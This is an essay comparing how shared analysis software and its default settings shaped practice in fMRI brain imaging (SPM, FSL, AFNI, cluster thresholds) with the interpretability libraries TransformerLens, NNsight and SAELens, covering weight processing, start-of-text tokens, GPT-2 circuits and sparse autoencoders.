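# Shared software standards in interpretability research and the precedent of brain imaging

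## The common tools of brain imaging and of interpretability

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Since the 1990s, researchers have mostly analysed these scans with three free software packages: SPM, FSL and AFNI. Interpretability, a younger field, explains what a neural network does by examining its internal representations and computations. Its researchers have also come to rely on a few common libraries, including TransformerLens, NNsight and SAELens. Common tools save labour and make results easier to compare, but their developers' choices, and sometimes mistakes, affect the work of everyone who uses them. Brain imaging has about thirty years of experience with these benefits and problems, so it is a useful precedent for interpretability, though the two fields' data differ considerably.

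### What an fMRI analysis does

In a typical fMRI experiment, a person lies in the scanner and does a task, such as looking at faces and then at houses, while the scanner takes an image of the brain every few seconds. Each image is made up of small cubes called voxels, which are the units researchers test. The experiment produces a series of measurements for each voxel, and the researcher wants to know which voxels respond more to faces than to houses.

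The first steps make the images comparable. People move their heads, so the software estimates six numbers for each scan (three shifts and three rotations) that align it with the first one. Brains also differ in shape and size, so the software warps each of them onto a standard template. Then it smooths the images by replacing the value at each voxel with a weighted average of the values around it. *SPM* (Ashburner, 2012), a history of that package by one of its developers, gives a typical smoothing width of about 16 millimetres for the 1994 version.

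Next the software fits the same linear model separately at every voxel:

y = Xβ + e

Here y is the voxel's series of measurements. X, the design matrix, records when each condition occurred, adjusted for the delay with which blood flow follows neural activity. The values in β are the strengths of the voxel's response to each condition, and e is the variation the model doesn't explain. To compare faces with houses, the software divides the difference between their β values by the standard error of that difference, which gives a t statistic. Repeating this for every voxel produces a map of t values, the "statistical parametric map" that SPM is named after. For a group study, the software computes an image of the β differences for each person and then runs a second test across people.

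The last step, deciding which parts of the map to believe, is the hardest. With 100,000 voxels and a threshold of p = 0.001, pure noise would produce about a hundred apparent activations. Researchers therefore try to control the familywise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive anywhere in the analysis. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, but it is too strict here because neighbouring voxels have similar values. SPM's developers instead used random field theory, a branch of mathematics that predicts how high a peak, or how large a blob, chance alone would produce in a smooth map.

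Voxelwise inference tests the heights of peaks. Clusterwise inference groups neighbouring voxels that pass an initial threshold, called the cluster-defining threshold, and tests whether each group is larger than chance would explain. It picks up weaker effects, but a significant cluster indicates only that there is some activation somewhere inside it. The method can also produce far too many false positives when the cluster-defining threshold is lenient. It is still the usual choice, and *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) found it in 270 of 388 papers.

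### Who wrote SPM, AFNI and FSL

Karl Friston began SPM around 1991 at the Hammersmith Hospital in London. The scans there came from positron emission tomography, an older technique that follows a radioactive tracer through the body. Researchers at the time drew outlines around brain structures by hand and compared the averages inside them. Ashburner complains that this reduced hundreds of thousands of measurements to a few. Friston gave the program to collaborators, and within a few years it was the most popular way to analyse studies of blood flow in the brain. For the 1994 version he rewrote the code, cutting it from 33,500 lines to 5,700, and added a button for each stage: "Realign", "Normalize", "Smooth" and "Statistics". The help button included a guide to writing the methods section of a paper.

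AFNI also dates from 1994. Robert Cox wrote it for researchers at the Medical College of Wisconsin who wanted to place their results in the coordinates of a standard brain atlas. Cox (2011) recalls in *AFNI* that most groups then used home-grown software and knew little about what other sites were doing. He took the project to the US National Institutes of Health in 2001. FSL came from Oxford, where a centre for functional MRI opened in 1998 with Steve Smith leading its analysis group. The group's programs were at first plugins for MEDx, a commercial package. To make FSL self-contained, the group had to write its own versions of several existing algorithms. Jenkinson, Beckmann and colleagues (2012) single out in *FSL* the cluster test originally developed for SPM as one that took particular care.

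So three teams wrote separate code for much the same statistics. All the major fMRI packages now include the linear model with a blood-flow adjustment that SPM introduced, according to *SPM* (Zeidman, Ashburner and colleagues, 2025). A programming error in AFNI affects only AFNI's users, but a weak assumption in a method that all three packages share can affect nearly the whole field.

In Yeung's survey, SPM accounted for 52.1% of the 388 task-based studies from 2017, FSL for 20.4% and AFNI for 18.3%, or about nine in ten together. The next most common package, BrainVoyager, had 2.8%. Yeung left out studies of resting-state activity, connectivity and multi-voxel patterns, so these shares may not hold for fMRI beyond classic activation studies.

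### What an interpretability experiment does

People have looked inside neural networks for decades. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts its history with work from the 1960s and 1980s. Most current work is on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP), which processes each position separately. Both add their results to a running total. At the end, the model computes a score for every possible next token.

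A network's activations are the numbers it computes at intermediate steps for a given input. A hook is a point in the code where a library lets the researcher read or change an activation. In nearly every experiment, researchers run the model, read some activations, change them, and compare the new output with the original. In *NNSIGHT AND NDIF*, for example, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) run an open model with eight billion parameters on the words "The truth is the" and set three neurons in one layer to 10. The model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth".

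Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run of the same model. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of Italy is", stores one activation, and inserts it at the same place during a run on "The capital of Spain is". If the answer moves from Madrid towards Rome, that place carries information about the country. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) introduces the method with this pair of prompts. Ablation, a cruder change, removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average.

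A circuit is a subset of a network's components said to carry out one task. In the best-known case, GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit for this task, including several "name mover" heads that attend to the correct name and copy it. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, tested the circuit again with new software. They patched one head at a time with its output on a corrupted prompt and measured how much higher the correct name scored than the wrong one. Three name mover heads from the original study produced the three largest drops in this gap. But when the researchers ablated those three heads, setting them to their average, the gap barely changed, from 3.484 to 3.520. Both measurements are exact, but the patching suggests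 that the heads are important to the answer, while the ablation casts doubt on whether the model needs them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of a large set, in the hope that each feature stands for something a person can name. Bayat Makou and colleagues fed six sentences about California through an SAE for one of Google's Gemma models and looked for features that were active on the state's name. They picked one and added its vector to the model's activations on unrelated prompts. At the highest strength they tried, the model only repeated "California" or "Sacramento". This shows that the feature is related to California, though, as they point out, it could also respond to other things.

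### The interpretability libraries

The first studies of this kind used hand-written hooks in PyTorch, the general programming framework in which these models run. Such code rarely carries over to another model because even the layers have different names, such as "transformer.h" in GPT-2 and "model.layers" in Meta's LLaMA.

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, because the open-source tools for looking inside models frustrated him. It started as a reimplementation, a library with its own rewritten version of each model. According to its *Getting Started* guide, a single implementation serves many similar models, so a researcher can switch models by changing a name. However, somebody has to adapt every new architecture by hand, and the rewritten model may not give quite the same numbers as the original, as Dumas (2025) stresses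 in *nnterp*.

NNsight, from David Bau's group at Northeastern University, is a wrapper, a layer of code that gives uniform access to a model while leaving the original implementation in place. Its companion service, NDIF, keeps large models loaded and runs researchers' experiments on them remotely. Dumas's nnterp is a thin layer on top of NNsight that gives corresponding parts of different models the same names. With pyvene, developed mainly at Stanford, researchers write an intervention as a configuration, which they can share along with the model.

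The other two tools deal mostly with features. SAELens, by Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin, trains sparse autoencoders and loads ones that others have published. Neuronpedia, a website created by the engineer Johnny Lin, lets anyone search more than 50 million features and other vectors from inside models without a graphics processor of their own. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced the release of the website's code and four terabytes of data.

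It is harder to say how widely researchers use each of these libraries than it is for the imaging packages. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, calls TransformerLens a key practical tool, and Bayat Makou and colleagues call it widely used, but these are judgements rather than counts like Yeung's. The libraries also depend on one another. MURANO, the framework of Bayat Makou and colleagues, gets its models through nnterp, which runs on NNsight, which commonly loads models in the form that the company Hugging Face distributes. A change at the bottom of this chain can affect everything above it. SPM, FSL and AFNI share ideas, but each can run without the others.

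### Four things that can become a standard

"Standard tool" can mean any of four things, which spread and go wrong in different ways.

A library is the clearest case because many people run the same code. Cox argued that fMRI research should not depend on one source of software, because failures in that software "could easily contaminate the entire FMRI-based literature for a long time".

A default is the setting a program uses when the user chooses nothing. Because a default is not a bug, it can remain after all of the program's bugs are fixed. FSL's default cluster-defining threshold was p = 0.01, and most FSL studies in Yeung's sample used it, although methodologists had recommended 0.001. Version 3.0 of TransformerLens changed an important default, whether the library alters a model's weights on loading.

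A common data format lets one program read what another has written. AFNI first stored its images in Cox's own format, which other software could not readily use. In the late 1990s the National Institutes of Health became concerned about this, and a working group with members from most of the major fMRI software teams produced a common format, NIfTI-1. Interpretability has partial counterparts. SAELens can load any SAE trained with it from Hugging Face by name, and NNsight can save an entire experiment as a file. Researchers can share a format without sharing a method, so a common format carries less risk than a common library.

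The fourth is a test suite, a set of checks that a tool or a result has to pass. When a user loads a model, nnterp checks, among other things, that the activations have the expected shapes, that each head's attention weights add up to 1, and that interventions change the output. Dumas describes these as sanity checks, not proof of correctness. The package includes them, and researchers can run them on their own models.

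### Where the comparison is weak

Much of SPM, FSL and AFNI exists because brain data are noisy and expensive. The median study in Yeung's survey had 33 participants, and three quarters of the studies had 50 or fewer. Some of the noise can also be mistaken for signal. Ashburner notes that if people move their heads in time with the task, a trace of that movement remains even after perfect realignment. Researchers also can't check their results against the true mechanism in the brain that produced the scan, because nobody knows what it is.

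Unlike a brain imager, an interpretability researcher with access to a model's weights can read every activation exactly and rerun the same input as often as she likes, changing one number at a time. She can also scramble the weights, which no one can do with a brain, and apply her method to a network that has learned nothing. If the method finds the same structure there, something is wrong with the method. Because she can read activations exactly, a single run of a network has no close equivalent to errors like those of cluster inference, which come from misjudging what noise looks like in a smooth map. Statistical error returns when researchers generalise from a few dozen prompts to a model's overall behaviour, or from one model to others.

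The tools also cover different parts of the analysis. SPM covers every stage from the raw scans to a thresholded map, and the user chooses or accepts a setting at each one. A hook library gives access to activations and leaves more of the choices to the researcher, such as which prompts to compare, which component to change and what to measure. Some of the habits that fMRI packages fixed in their menus may therefore be set in interpretability by tutorials and copied code, where they are harder to count.

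Exact reading requires a library that runs the model faithfully, and a reimplementation may not quite do so. It also requires the weights, which the companies behind the leading commercial models keep secret. Even with open weights, a model's size can be an obstacle. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite a model of 530 billion parameters that needs a terabyte of graphics memory just to run. As the name mover heads show, a researcher can know every number in a small network and still be unsure what a component is for.

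## How default settings become a field's usual practice

A cluster test on fMRI data requires a cluster-defining threshold, and for many years the three main packages differed in the default they set, if any. *Can Parametric Statistical Methods Be Trusted for fMRI Based Group Studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015) lists defaults of p = 0.001 (z of about 3.1) in SPM and p = 0.01 (z of about 2.3) in FSL, and none in AFNI. Default smoothing also differed, at 8 millimetres in SPM, 5 in FSL and 4 in AFNI.

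The threshold affects what a finding means. At a looser threshold, more voxels pass, so clusters grow and must be larger to count as significant. In *Cluster-extent based thresholding in fMRI analyses*, Woo, Krishnan and Wager (2014) calculated that, in images of typical smoothness, a significant cluster needed more than 1,899 voxels at p = 0.01 but about 520 at p = 0.001. The average region in a widely used brain atlas has 995 voxels, so at FSL's default a significant cluster will often spread over several regions. In their heat-pain data from 33 people, one cluster at p = 0.01 covered more than eleven regions, including the insula, thalamus and cerebellum. The test doesn't show which of those regions were active. Looser thresholds also produce more false positives, because real brain images don't fit the assumptions of the cluster theory.

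### What researchers chose

Woo and colleagues surveyed 814 fMRI studies that seven leading journals published in 2010 and 2011. Of these, 607 used cluster thresholds, and in 123 of the 607 the authors had not reported enough for a reader to work out the cluster-defining threshold. Thomas Nichols later published the counts for 480 of the remaining studies in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016):

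| Cluster-defining threshold | SPM (default 0.001) | FSL (default 0.01) | AFNI (no default) | BrainVoyager | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| looser than 0.01 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 44 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.005 | 48 | 1 | 24 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 206 | 11 | 13 | 20 | 5 |
| stricter than 0.001 | 16 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 298 | 68 | 57 | 40 | 17 |

SPM and FSL each had a default, and about two thirds of the studies using each package used exactly that value (206 of 298 for SPM and 44 of 68 for FSL). Only one in seven of all the studies used FSL, but more than half of the studies at exactly 0.01 did. AFNI users' choices varied more, and the most common, 0.005, was not the default in either SPM or FSL.

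The pattern was much the same in 2017. Yeung found a threshold of 0.001 or stricter in 70.9% of SPM studies, 37.6% of AFNI studies and 23.1% of FSL studies.

### Are the defaults the cause?

Woo and colleagues call the software's default the largest determinant of the threshold. Their evidence is a comparison of proportions, and researchers or their laboratories chose the software rather than being assigned it at random. Groups that prefer FSL might differ from groups that prefer SPM in what they study and how much they worry about missing weak effects.

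The table's details make that explanation less convincing. If FSL had simply attracted people who wanted a more sensitive test, some of them should have used a threshold of 0.005, as 24 AFNI studies and 48 SPM studies did, but only one FSL study used it. It would also be odd to learn a new package to get a looser threshold, since users can change the threshold in any of the packages by typing a different number.

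SPM's figures are weaker evidence than FSL's that defaults shape practice. Methodologists came to recommend SPM's default of 0.001, so many SPM users may have chosen it on its merits. And a quarter of the SPM studies (76 of 298) used a looser threshold than the default, which shows that people do override defaults.

Habit is harder to rule out. A doctoral student may never see the default because she starts from her supervisor's script, which already sets the value to 0.01. Surveys of published papers can't separate this kind of habit from a direct effect of the software. But the supervisor may well have taken the number from the software, in which case the default still explains the student's setting, though with a delay.

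Researchers also take thresholds from papers. Lieberman and Cunningham (2009) recommended an uncorrected p below 0.005 together with a minimum cluster of 10 or 20 voxels. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* found that 152 papers cited the article to justify their threshold, but only 30 of them used either recommended combination. Most of the others used a different combination of p-value and cluster size. These papers and Woo's are not matched samples, so the comparison is rough, but people seem to copy a number more exactly when it is already in the software than when they have to take it from an article.

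### What happened when developers changed a default

FSL's default threshold of 0.01 had some support in the literature at first. A user asked on FSL's mailing list whether he could justify z = 1.7, a threshold even looser than the default. The reply, which YNiC, the neuroimaging centre in York, passed on to its users, said he could not. It cited a 1999 paper that gave 0.01 as a practical limit for accurate results, and studies from 2003 and 2010 that found even 0.01 unreliable and recommended 0.001.

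FSL's developers changed the default on 25 April 2017, about fourteen years after the first of those warnings. A single line in the long release history for version 5.0.10 records the new value for FEAT, the package's main analysis program, as 3.1 on the z scale.

Yeung's survey came too early to show the effect. He searched for papers on 20 July 2017, less than three months after the release, and most of the analyses in them would have been finished well before it. His figures do show what happened while the old default remained in place against methodologists' advice. In Woo's counts, 14 of 68 FSL studies (21%) used a threshold of 0.001 or stricter, and by 2017 this had risen only to 23.1%. Among AFNI users, who had no default to override, the share rose from 26% to 37.6%. The samples are small and come from different sets of journals, so the gap between the two packages may be partly noise.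 For all packages together, *Cluster Failure Revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) reports that 24% of cluster studies in Woo's sample and 26.7% in Yeung's used a threshold of 0.01 or looser, so the share had not fallen despite several years of published advice.

GingerALE, another imaging program, pools the brain coordinates from many studies into a meta-analysis. *Trends in the sample size, statistics, and contributions to the BrainMap database* (Yeung, Robertson and colleagues, 2022) examined 603 of these meta-analyses from 2010 to 2019. In the early years, more than 80% controlled the false discovery rate at the voxel level, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported voxels. In 2016 a new version of GingerALE made cluster-level control of the familywise error rate the default, and that method quickly became the most popular.

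The new default may not explain the whole shift, because two other things happened in the same year. Simon Eickhoff and colleagues published simulations and advised researchers to avoid the old correction, and a technical report described errors in earlier versions of the program, which gave users a reason to upgrade. Yeung and colleagues credit all of these together. They also found the new method more often in meta-analyses with more source papers (40.6%, against 27.7% in smaller ones), so some researchers probably chose it deliberately. I don't think the FSL and GingerALE cases can separate the effect of the default from that of the advice, since only FSL shows advice acting alone, and there it had very little effect.

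### How TransformerLens changed a model's weights on loading

A comparable default in TransformerLens takes effect before the researcher has analysed anything. The library's migration guide lists three changes that its old loading function made to a model's weights by default: folding the LayerNorm weights, centring the weights that write to the residual stream (the usual name for a transformer's running total), and centring the output matrix. They leave the model's output probabilities unchanged, apart from rounding, but alter its internal values.

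LayerNorm is a step that rescales the residual stream before a layer reads it. For a list of numbers x with mean m and standard deviation s, it computes

n = (x − m) / s

LayerNorm(x) = γn + β

where γ and β are lists of learned numbers, one for each position in x. The next layer then multiplies the result by a matrix W and adds a bias b. Folding moves γ and β into that layer:

W(γn + β) + b = (Wγ)n + (Wβ + b)

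Here Wγ is W with each column multiplied by the matching entry of γ. The two sides are equal, so the layer's output is unchanged. But the layer now receives n from LayerNorm instead of γn + β, and its weights are different.

Centring the writing weights works because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, m. Suppose the residual stream holds (3, 1, 2). Subtracting its mean, 2, gives (1, −1, 0) and reduces its length from 3.74 to 1.41. LayerNorm, before γ and β, gives (1.22, −1.22, 0) for both vectors. TransformerLens centres what each component writes, which also centres the total, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Every layer therefore gets the same input and computes the same result as before.

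The output matrix turns the final vector into one score per token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Subtracting the same number c from every score has no effect, because the factor e^(−c) cancels:

e^(zᵢ − c) / Σ e^(zⱼ − c) = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

If three tokens have scores (3, 1, 2), their probabilities are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the scores (1, −1, 0) give the same probabilities.

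The guide's setting for restoring the old behaviour also folds the value biases into the layer's shared bias. Value biases are constants that some models add to the information an attention head moves. The library can fold them because a head's attention weights sum to 1, so the head always moves the full constant.

### Why centring can break a model with RMSNorm

Many newer models, including LLaMA and Gemma, use RMSNorm in place of LayerNorm. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the numbers without first subtracting their mean. It turns (3, 1, 2) into (1.39, 0.46, 0.93). Subtracting the mean beforehand gives (1, −1, 0), which RMSNorm turns into (1.22, −1.22, 0). The next layer then gets a different input, and the model may make different predictions. A library therefore has to check which normalisation a model uses before it centres the writing weights.

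The other two steps are safer. Folding works with RMSNorm, which has a γ but usually no β. Centring the output matrix relies only on softmax giving the same output when a constant is added to every score. It still fails in a model such as Gemma 2, which squeezes its scores into a fixed range before softmax, because subtracting a constant before the squeeze changes the gaps between scores.

### Which analyses the processing affects

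A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. A probe that adds the three numbers in the example gives 6 on the original vector and 0 on the centred one. Retraining the probe on centred activations fixes most of this discrepancy, but it can't recover information that was only in the mean. The model's layers can't read the mean through LayerNorm either, so a probe that succeeds only on the original activations may rely on information the model doesn't use.

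Measures of similarity can change even more. The vectors (3, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.71. After centring they become (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), which point in opposite directions. The effect is this large because the mean makes up most of both vectors. In a real model, the effect depends on how large the mean is.

Centring causes the same problem for an SAE as for a probe, but for thousands of features at once. Each feature switches on when a weighted sum of the activations passes a threshold, and centring shifts that sum by a different amount for each feature and each input. Someone who trains an SAE on centred activations and runs it on the original ones may see the wrong features switch on, and might conclude that the SAE is faulty.

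The processing is most useful for direct logit attribution, which splits a token's final score into the contributions of individual components. If a component adds (3, 1, 2) to the scores of three tokens that were level before, the second token's score rises by 1, but its probability falls from 0.33 to 0.09 because the other scores rise more. Centring the contribution gives (1, −1, 0), where the negative second entry matches the fall in probability. Researchers can also avoid this problem with the output matrix by measuring the difference between two tokens' scores, such as those for "Mary" and "John", because a constant added to both cancels out.

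Activation patching within one model is largely unaffected. If a researcher replaces a head's whole output with its output from another run, a LayerNorm model gives the same probabilities with either set of weights. But two researchers who set the same GPT-2 head's output to zero can measure different effects if they use different sets of weights, because GPT-2 has value biases. Zeroing the output in the original model also removes the head's bias, whereas in the processed model the bias has moved elsewhere and stays.

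### The start-of-text token

By default, TransformerLens also adds a special start-of-text token before the user's text, which is easy to overlook. Attention heads often attend to the first position when there is no useful information to move, and the extra token lets them do so without losing information from the first real word.

Adding a beginning-of-sequence token changes the model's input, so unlike the weight processing, it can change the predictions as well as the activations. Hugging Face's tokenizer for GPT-2 doesn't add this token, but its tokenizers for the LLaMA models normally do. Two libraries can therefore give different results for the same sentence with GPT-2 but matching results with a LLaMA model.

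The extra token also shifts every word by one position. In "When Mary and John went to the store", counting from zero, "Mary" is at position 1 without the extra token and at position 2 with it. A script written to patch "Mary" at position 1 will then patch "When" instead, without raising an error. Activations at the first position are also often far larger than the rest, and a few of them can dominate a mean over a short prompt.

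### The new defaults of 2026

Jonah Larson, the library's main maintainer, announced a new default for weight processing in *TransformerLens 3.0* on 17 April 2026. The new way of loading models wraps the Hugging Face implementation and keeps its original weights (Larson, 2026). Users who want the old processing have to call `enable_compatibility_mode`. The migration guide describes this as the biggest change in behaviour, a much more prominent notice than FSL's one line. It also lists the function that turns text into tokens among those that work as before, so the start-of-text default seems unchanged.

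The old names for places inside the model still work too, so someone can update the loading call in an old script, forget the compatibility command, and get activations with different values under the same names. The script won't crash, and the model's predictions will match the old ones, so a quick check of its output won't reveal the difference.

Readers also can't tell from the version number which weights a study used. The old loading function remains available throughout version 3 with its old defaults, and Larson intends to remove it in the next major version. So two papers that both report using TransformerLens 3.0 may have examined different activations. To compare them, a reader needs to know which loading function each used, which processing steps were on, and whether the prompts began with the extra token.

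Old results on LayerNorm models remain usable. A researcher with an SAE trained on the old library's residual stream can load the original weights and subtract the mean from each activation vector to get the kind of inputs the SAE was trained on. She can't recover the original activations from saved centred ones alone, because many different vectors become the same after centring. For example, (3, 1, 2) and (11, 9, 10) both become (1, −1, 0).

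## How tools steer the choice of methods and models

Defaults affect how researchers carry out a method they have already chosen, but common tools may also affect which method they choose and which model they study. The usual explanation starts with somebody writing a library that makes one method easy to use. Teachers and colleagues reuse the code in tutorials and papers, so newcomers learn that method first. As results accumulate in the method's terms (clusters, heads, features), new results become easier to publish and compare if they use the same terms. Anyone who prefers a different method then has to build the tools for it before starting on the research.

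The sociologist Joan Fujimura described something like this in cancer research. During the 1980s, laboratories that had studied cancer in different ways took up work on oncogenes, genes that can cause cancer when they are altered. Fujimura attributed the rush to what she called a standardised package, which combined a theory that traced cancer to such genes with recombinant DNA techniques that had become routine enough for a new laboratory to learn. A laboratory that adopted both had problems it could finish with the staff and money available. The theory attracted laboratories as well as the techniques did.

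In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur gave the idea a simple mathematical form. Suppose method A is worth a to a researcher on its merits and method B is worth b. Each earlier user of a method adds r to its value, through shared code, tutorials and results to compare with. If A has n_A earlier users and B has n_B, she compares

a + r·n_A with b + r·n_B

Even if she thinks A is better, she will choose B when

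n_B − n_A > (a − b) / r

Suppose a researcher values method A 5 points more than method B before counting other users, and each user adds 0.1 points to a method's value. The researcher will choose B once it leads by more than 50 users. When the lead is large enough that everyone chooses B, A gains no more users and the lead can only grow. Arthur called this lock-in, and the method that wins may be the worse one. An early lead matters much less when a method needs little shared code or training, because each user then adds little to its value.

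### Why so few fMRI researchers used permutation tests

Cluster tests in brain imaging look like a case of lock-in. The usual tests are parametric, meaning that they rely on assumptions about the noise in the images. A permutation test instead uses the data to estimate how large a cluster would arise by chance. If people don't respond differently to faces and houses, each person's difference image is as likely to be positive as negative. The software flips the signs of some people's images at random, repeats the group test and records the largest cluster. After a few thousand rounds, a cluster in the original data counts as significant if it is larger than 95% of the recorded ones. With twenty people, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible patterns of signs, so programs usually try a random sample of them.

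Thomas Nichols and Andrew Holmes published a primer on permutation tests, with worked examples, in 2002, but few of the studies in Yeung's survey used them. Only 6 of the 270 cluster-based studies did, along with 2 voxelwise studies. Nine more used threshold-free cluster enhancement, which normally relies on permutation. Together, these 17 studies make up less than 5% of the 371 that corrected for multiple comparisons. Of the other 264 cluster-based studies, 259 used parametric methods, including 92 that simulated noise on a computer (the Monte Carlo method), and 5 didn't report how they corrected their results.

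The fourth step of the explanation fits this case badly, because permutation tools already existed. Five studies in the survey used SnPM, a permutation add-on for SPM, and FSL had long included its own permutation program. But to use these tools, researchers still had to leave their package's usual workflow, learn another program and wait longer for the result.

Computing time was once a serious obstacle. A test with 5,000 rounds requires 5,000 group analyses instead of one, which was a heavy load for a 1990s workstation but much less of a burden by 2017. The Monte Carlo method also takes thousands of rounds, but each needs less computation because the program generates noise instead of reanalysing scans. Computing time alone probably can't explain why 92 studies used one method and 6 used the other.

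Some researchers also had reasons to stay with parametric tests. Permutation is awkward within one person's data because each scan resembles the one before it, and Yeung mentions that drawing inferences from non-parametric tests can cause other problems. Apart from a few methodological papers, ordinary users had little warning that the standard cluster test was failing. A 2016 journal guideline recommended a strict cluster-defining threshold unless researchers used permutation, which gave those who preferred loose thresholds a reason to switch to permutation. Many of the studies in Yeung's sample would have been too far along by then to be affected.

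Yeung's survey shows that a good alternative can stay rare for years after it becomes available, but not how much of this was due to the software. A better test would be to repeat the survey a few years after a package makes permutation testing part of its main analysis, as FSL did with its new threshold.

### GPT-2 small and other well-supported models

In interpretability, a model can become part of the standard toolkit. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 small completes the "Mary and John" sentences using 26 of its 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Researchers could then test new methods on a task with a published answer. TransformerLens supported the model, Joseph Bloom released SAEs for all of its residual stream layers in 2024, and Neuronpedia offered a page for each feature. *Reading Task Failure Off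 the Activations* (2026) cites all of these and studies GPT-2 small on the same task, seven years after the model's release.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured how far such habits had left researchers behind the open models available to them. They took 184 papers on the internals of open models from the references of a 2024 survey and recorded the largest model in each. Among the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. The median openly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times as large by 2024.

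These figures come from one survey's reference list, and the team had to estimate some MMLU scores from models of similar size. The team was also introducing a tool for studying large models, so it had an interest in showing a gap. The count doesn't record which library each paper used, so it can't distinguish a lack of software from a lack of hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attribute the gap to both. They say a laboratory with high-end graphics processors can study models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but the engineering gets much harder beyond that.

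Hardware can't explain the choice between two models of the same size, though, and the library may matter more there. Larson calls adding new models the biggest pain point in the first two versions of TransformerLens. Support lagged behind the field, and requests for particular models piled up. The library covered roughly two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out and 48 architectures at version 3.0. The requests are good evidence that people wanted to study models the library didn't offer, but they don't show what those people did while they waited. Some may have settled for a supported model, and others may have written their own hooks or moved to NNsight.

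The choice of model can also change the conclusions. In GPT-2, every attention head has its own keys and values, the numbers that determine which tokens the head attends to and what it copies from them. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares three types of circuit across six models. In the models with grouped-query attention, the circuits were concentrated in one or two heads, and ablating those heads cleanly disabled them. In models of comparable size with the older design, the circuits were spread out and varied with the input. If this holds generally, people who learned about circuits from GPT-2 may expect those in newer models to be more spread out and variable than they are. Six models are too few to rule out other explanations, such as differences in training data.

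### Sparse autoencoders as a ready-made package

Sparse autoencoders are probably interpretability's closest match to Fujimura's package, because they came with both a theory and the equipment. The theory was that a model packs more features into its activations than it has neurons, and that a wide enough dictionary could separate them. An SAE turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds h as b + Dz. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training looks for the values that minimise

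‖h − (b + Dz)‖² + λ·Ω(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and Ω(z), weighted by λ, penalizes using many features at once. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute but running a trained one takes little, so a single release can save many other people from training their own.

Two teams introduced sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for language models in 2023. By April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its two main goals as doing basic research on SAEs and scaling them to larger models. SAELens was released the same year, as was Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a large collection of trained SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Llama Scope, a similar collection, also came out that year. A student could now load features from a fairly capable model, look up their labels on Neuronpedia and begin an experiment without training anything.

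Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies: one from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, up to 12 October. They warn against reading these counts as a growth curve, because they chose the studies for a critical survey and dated each by its published version rather than its first appearance. The whole field was also growing, so a rise in papers on sparse autoencoders needn't mean a rise in their share of the field's research. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, says the field went from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

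In their breakdown by type of work, at least 64 of the 138 studies mainly used or compared existing SAEs, without designing new ones. The next largest group, studies that changed the geometry or structure of the features, had 22. We would expect this pattern if released SAEs made research easier, though most users of any successful instrument don't build their own.

Some researchers deliberately use the public SAEs. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses Google's SAEs and their published labels because it aims to audit what practitioners use. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) covers six models and takes all the SAEs for its main analysis from Neuronpedia. Sharing SAEs makes studies easier to compare, but the studies also inherit the same training choices. The developers of Qwen Scope, a collection of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models,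 filtered out activations with large norms before training. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that they didn't specify the threshold, so a researcher who downloads these SAEs can't tell exactly which activations were left out of training.

### What happened after the negative results

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried SAEs on a practical problem, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Linear probes trained directly on the activations did better and needed little compute, and the team announced that it was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

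Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion on a wider set of tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. SAEs looked promising at first for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods without SAEs did about as well. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, SAEs also seemed to have an advantage in classifiers that combine information from many tokens, until they were compared with ordinary probes that could combine tokens too. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and Google DeepMind's project, so the two results aren't fully independent.

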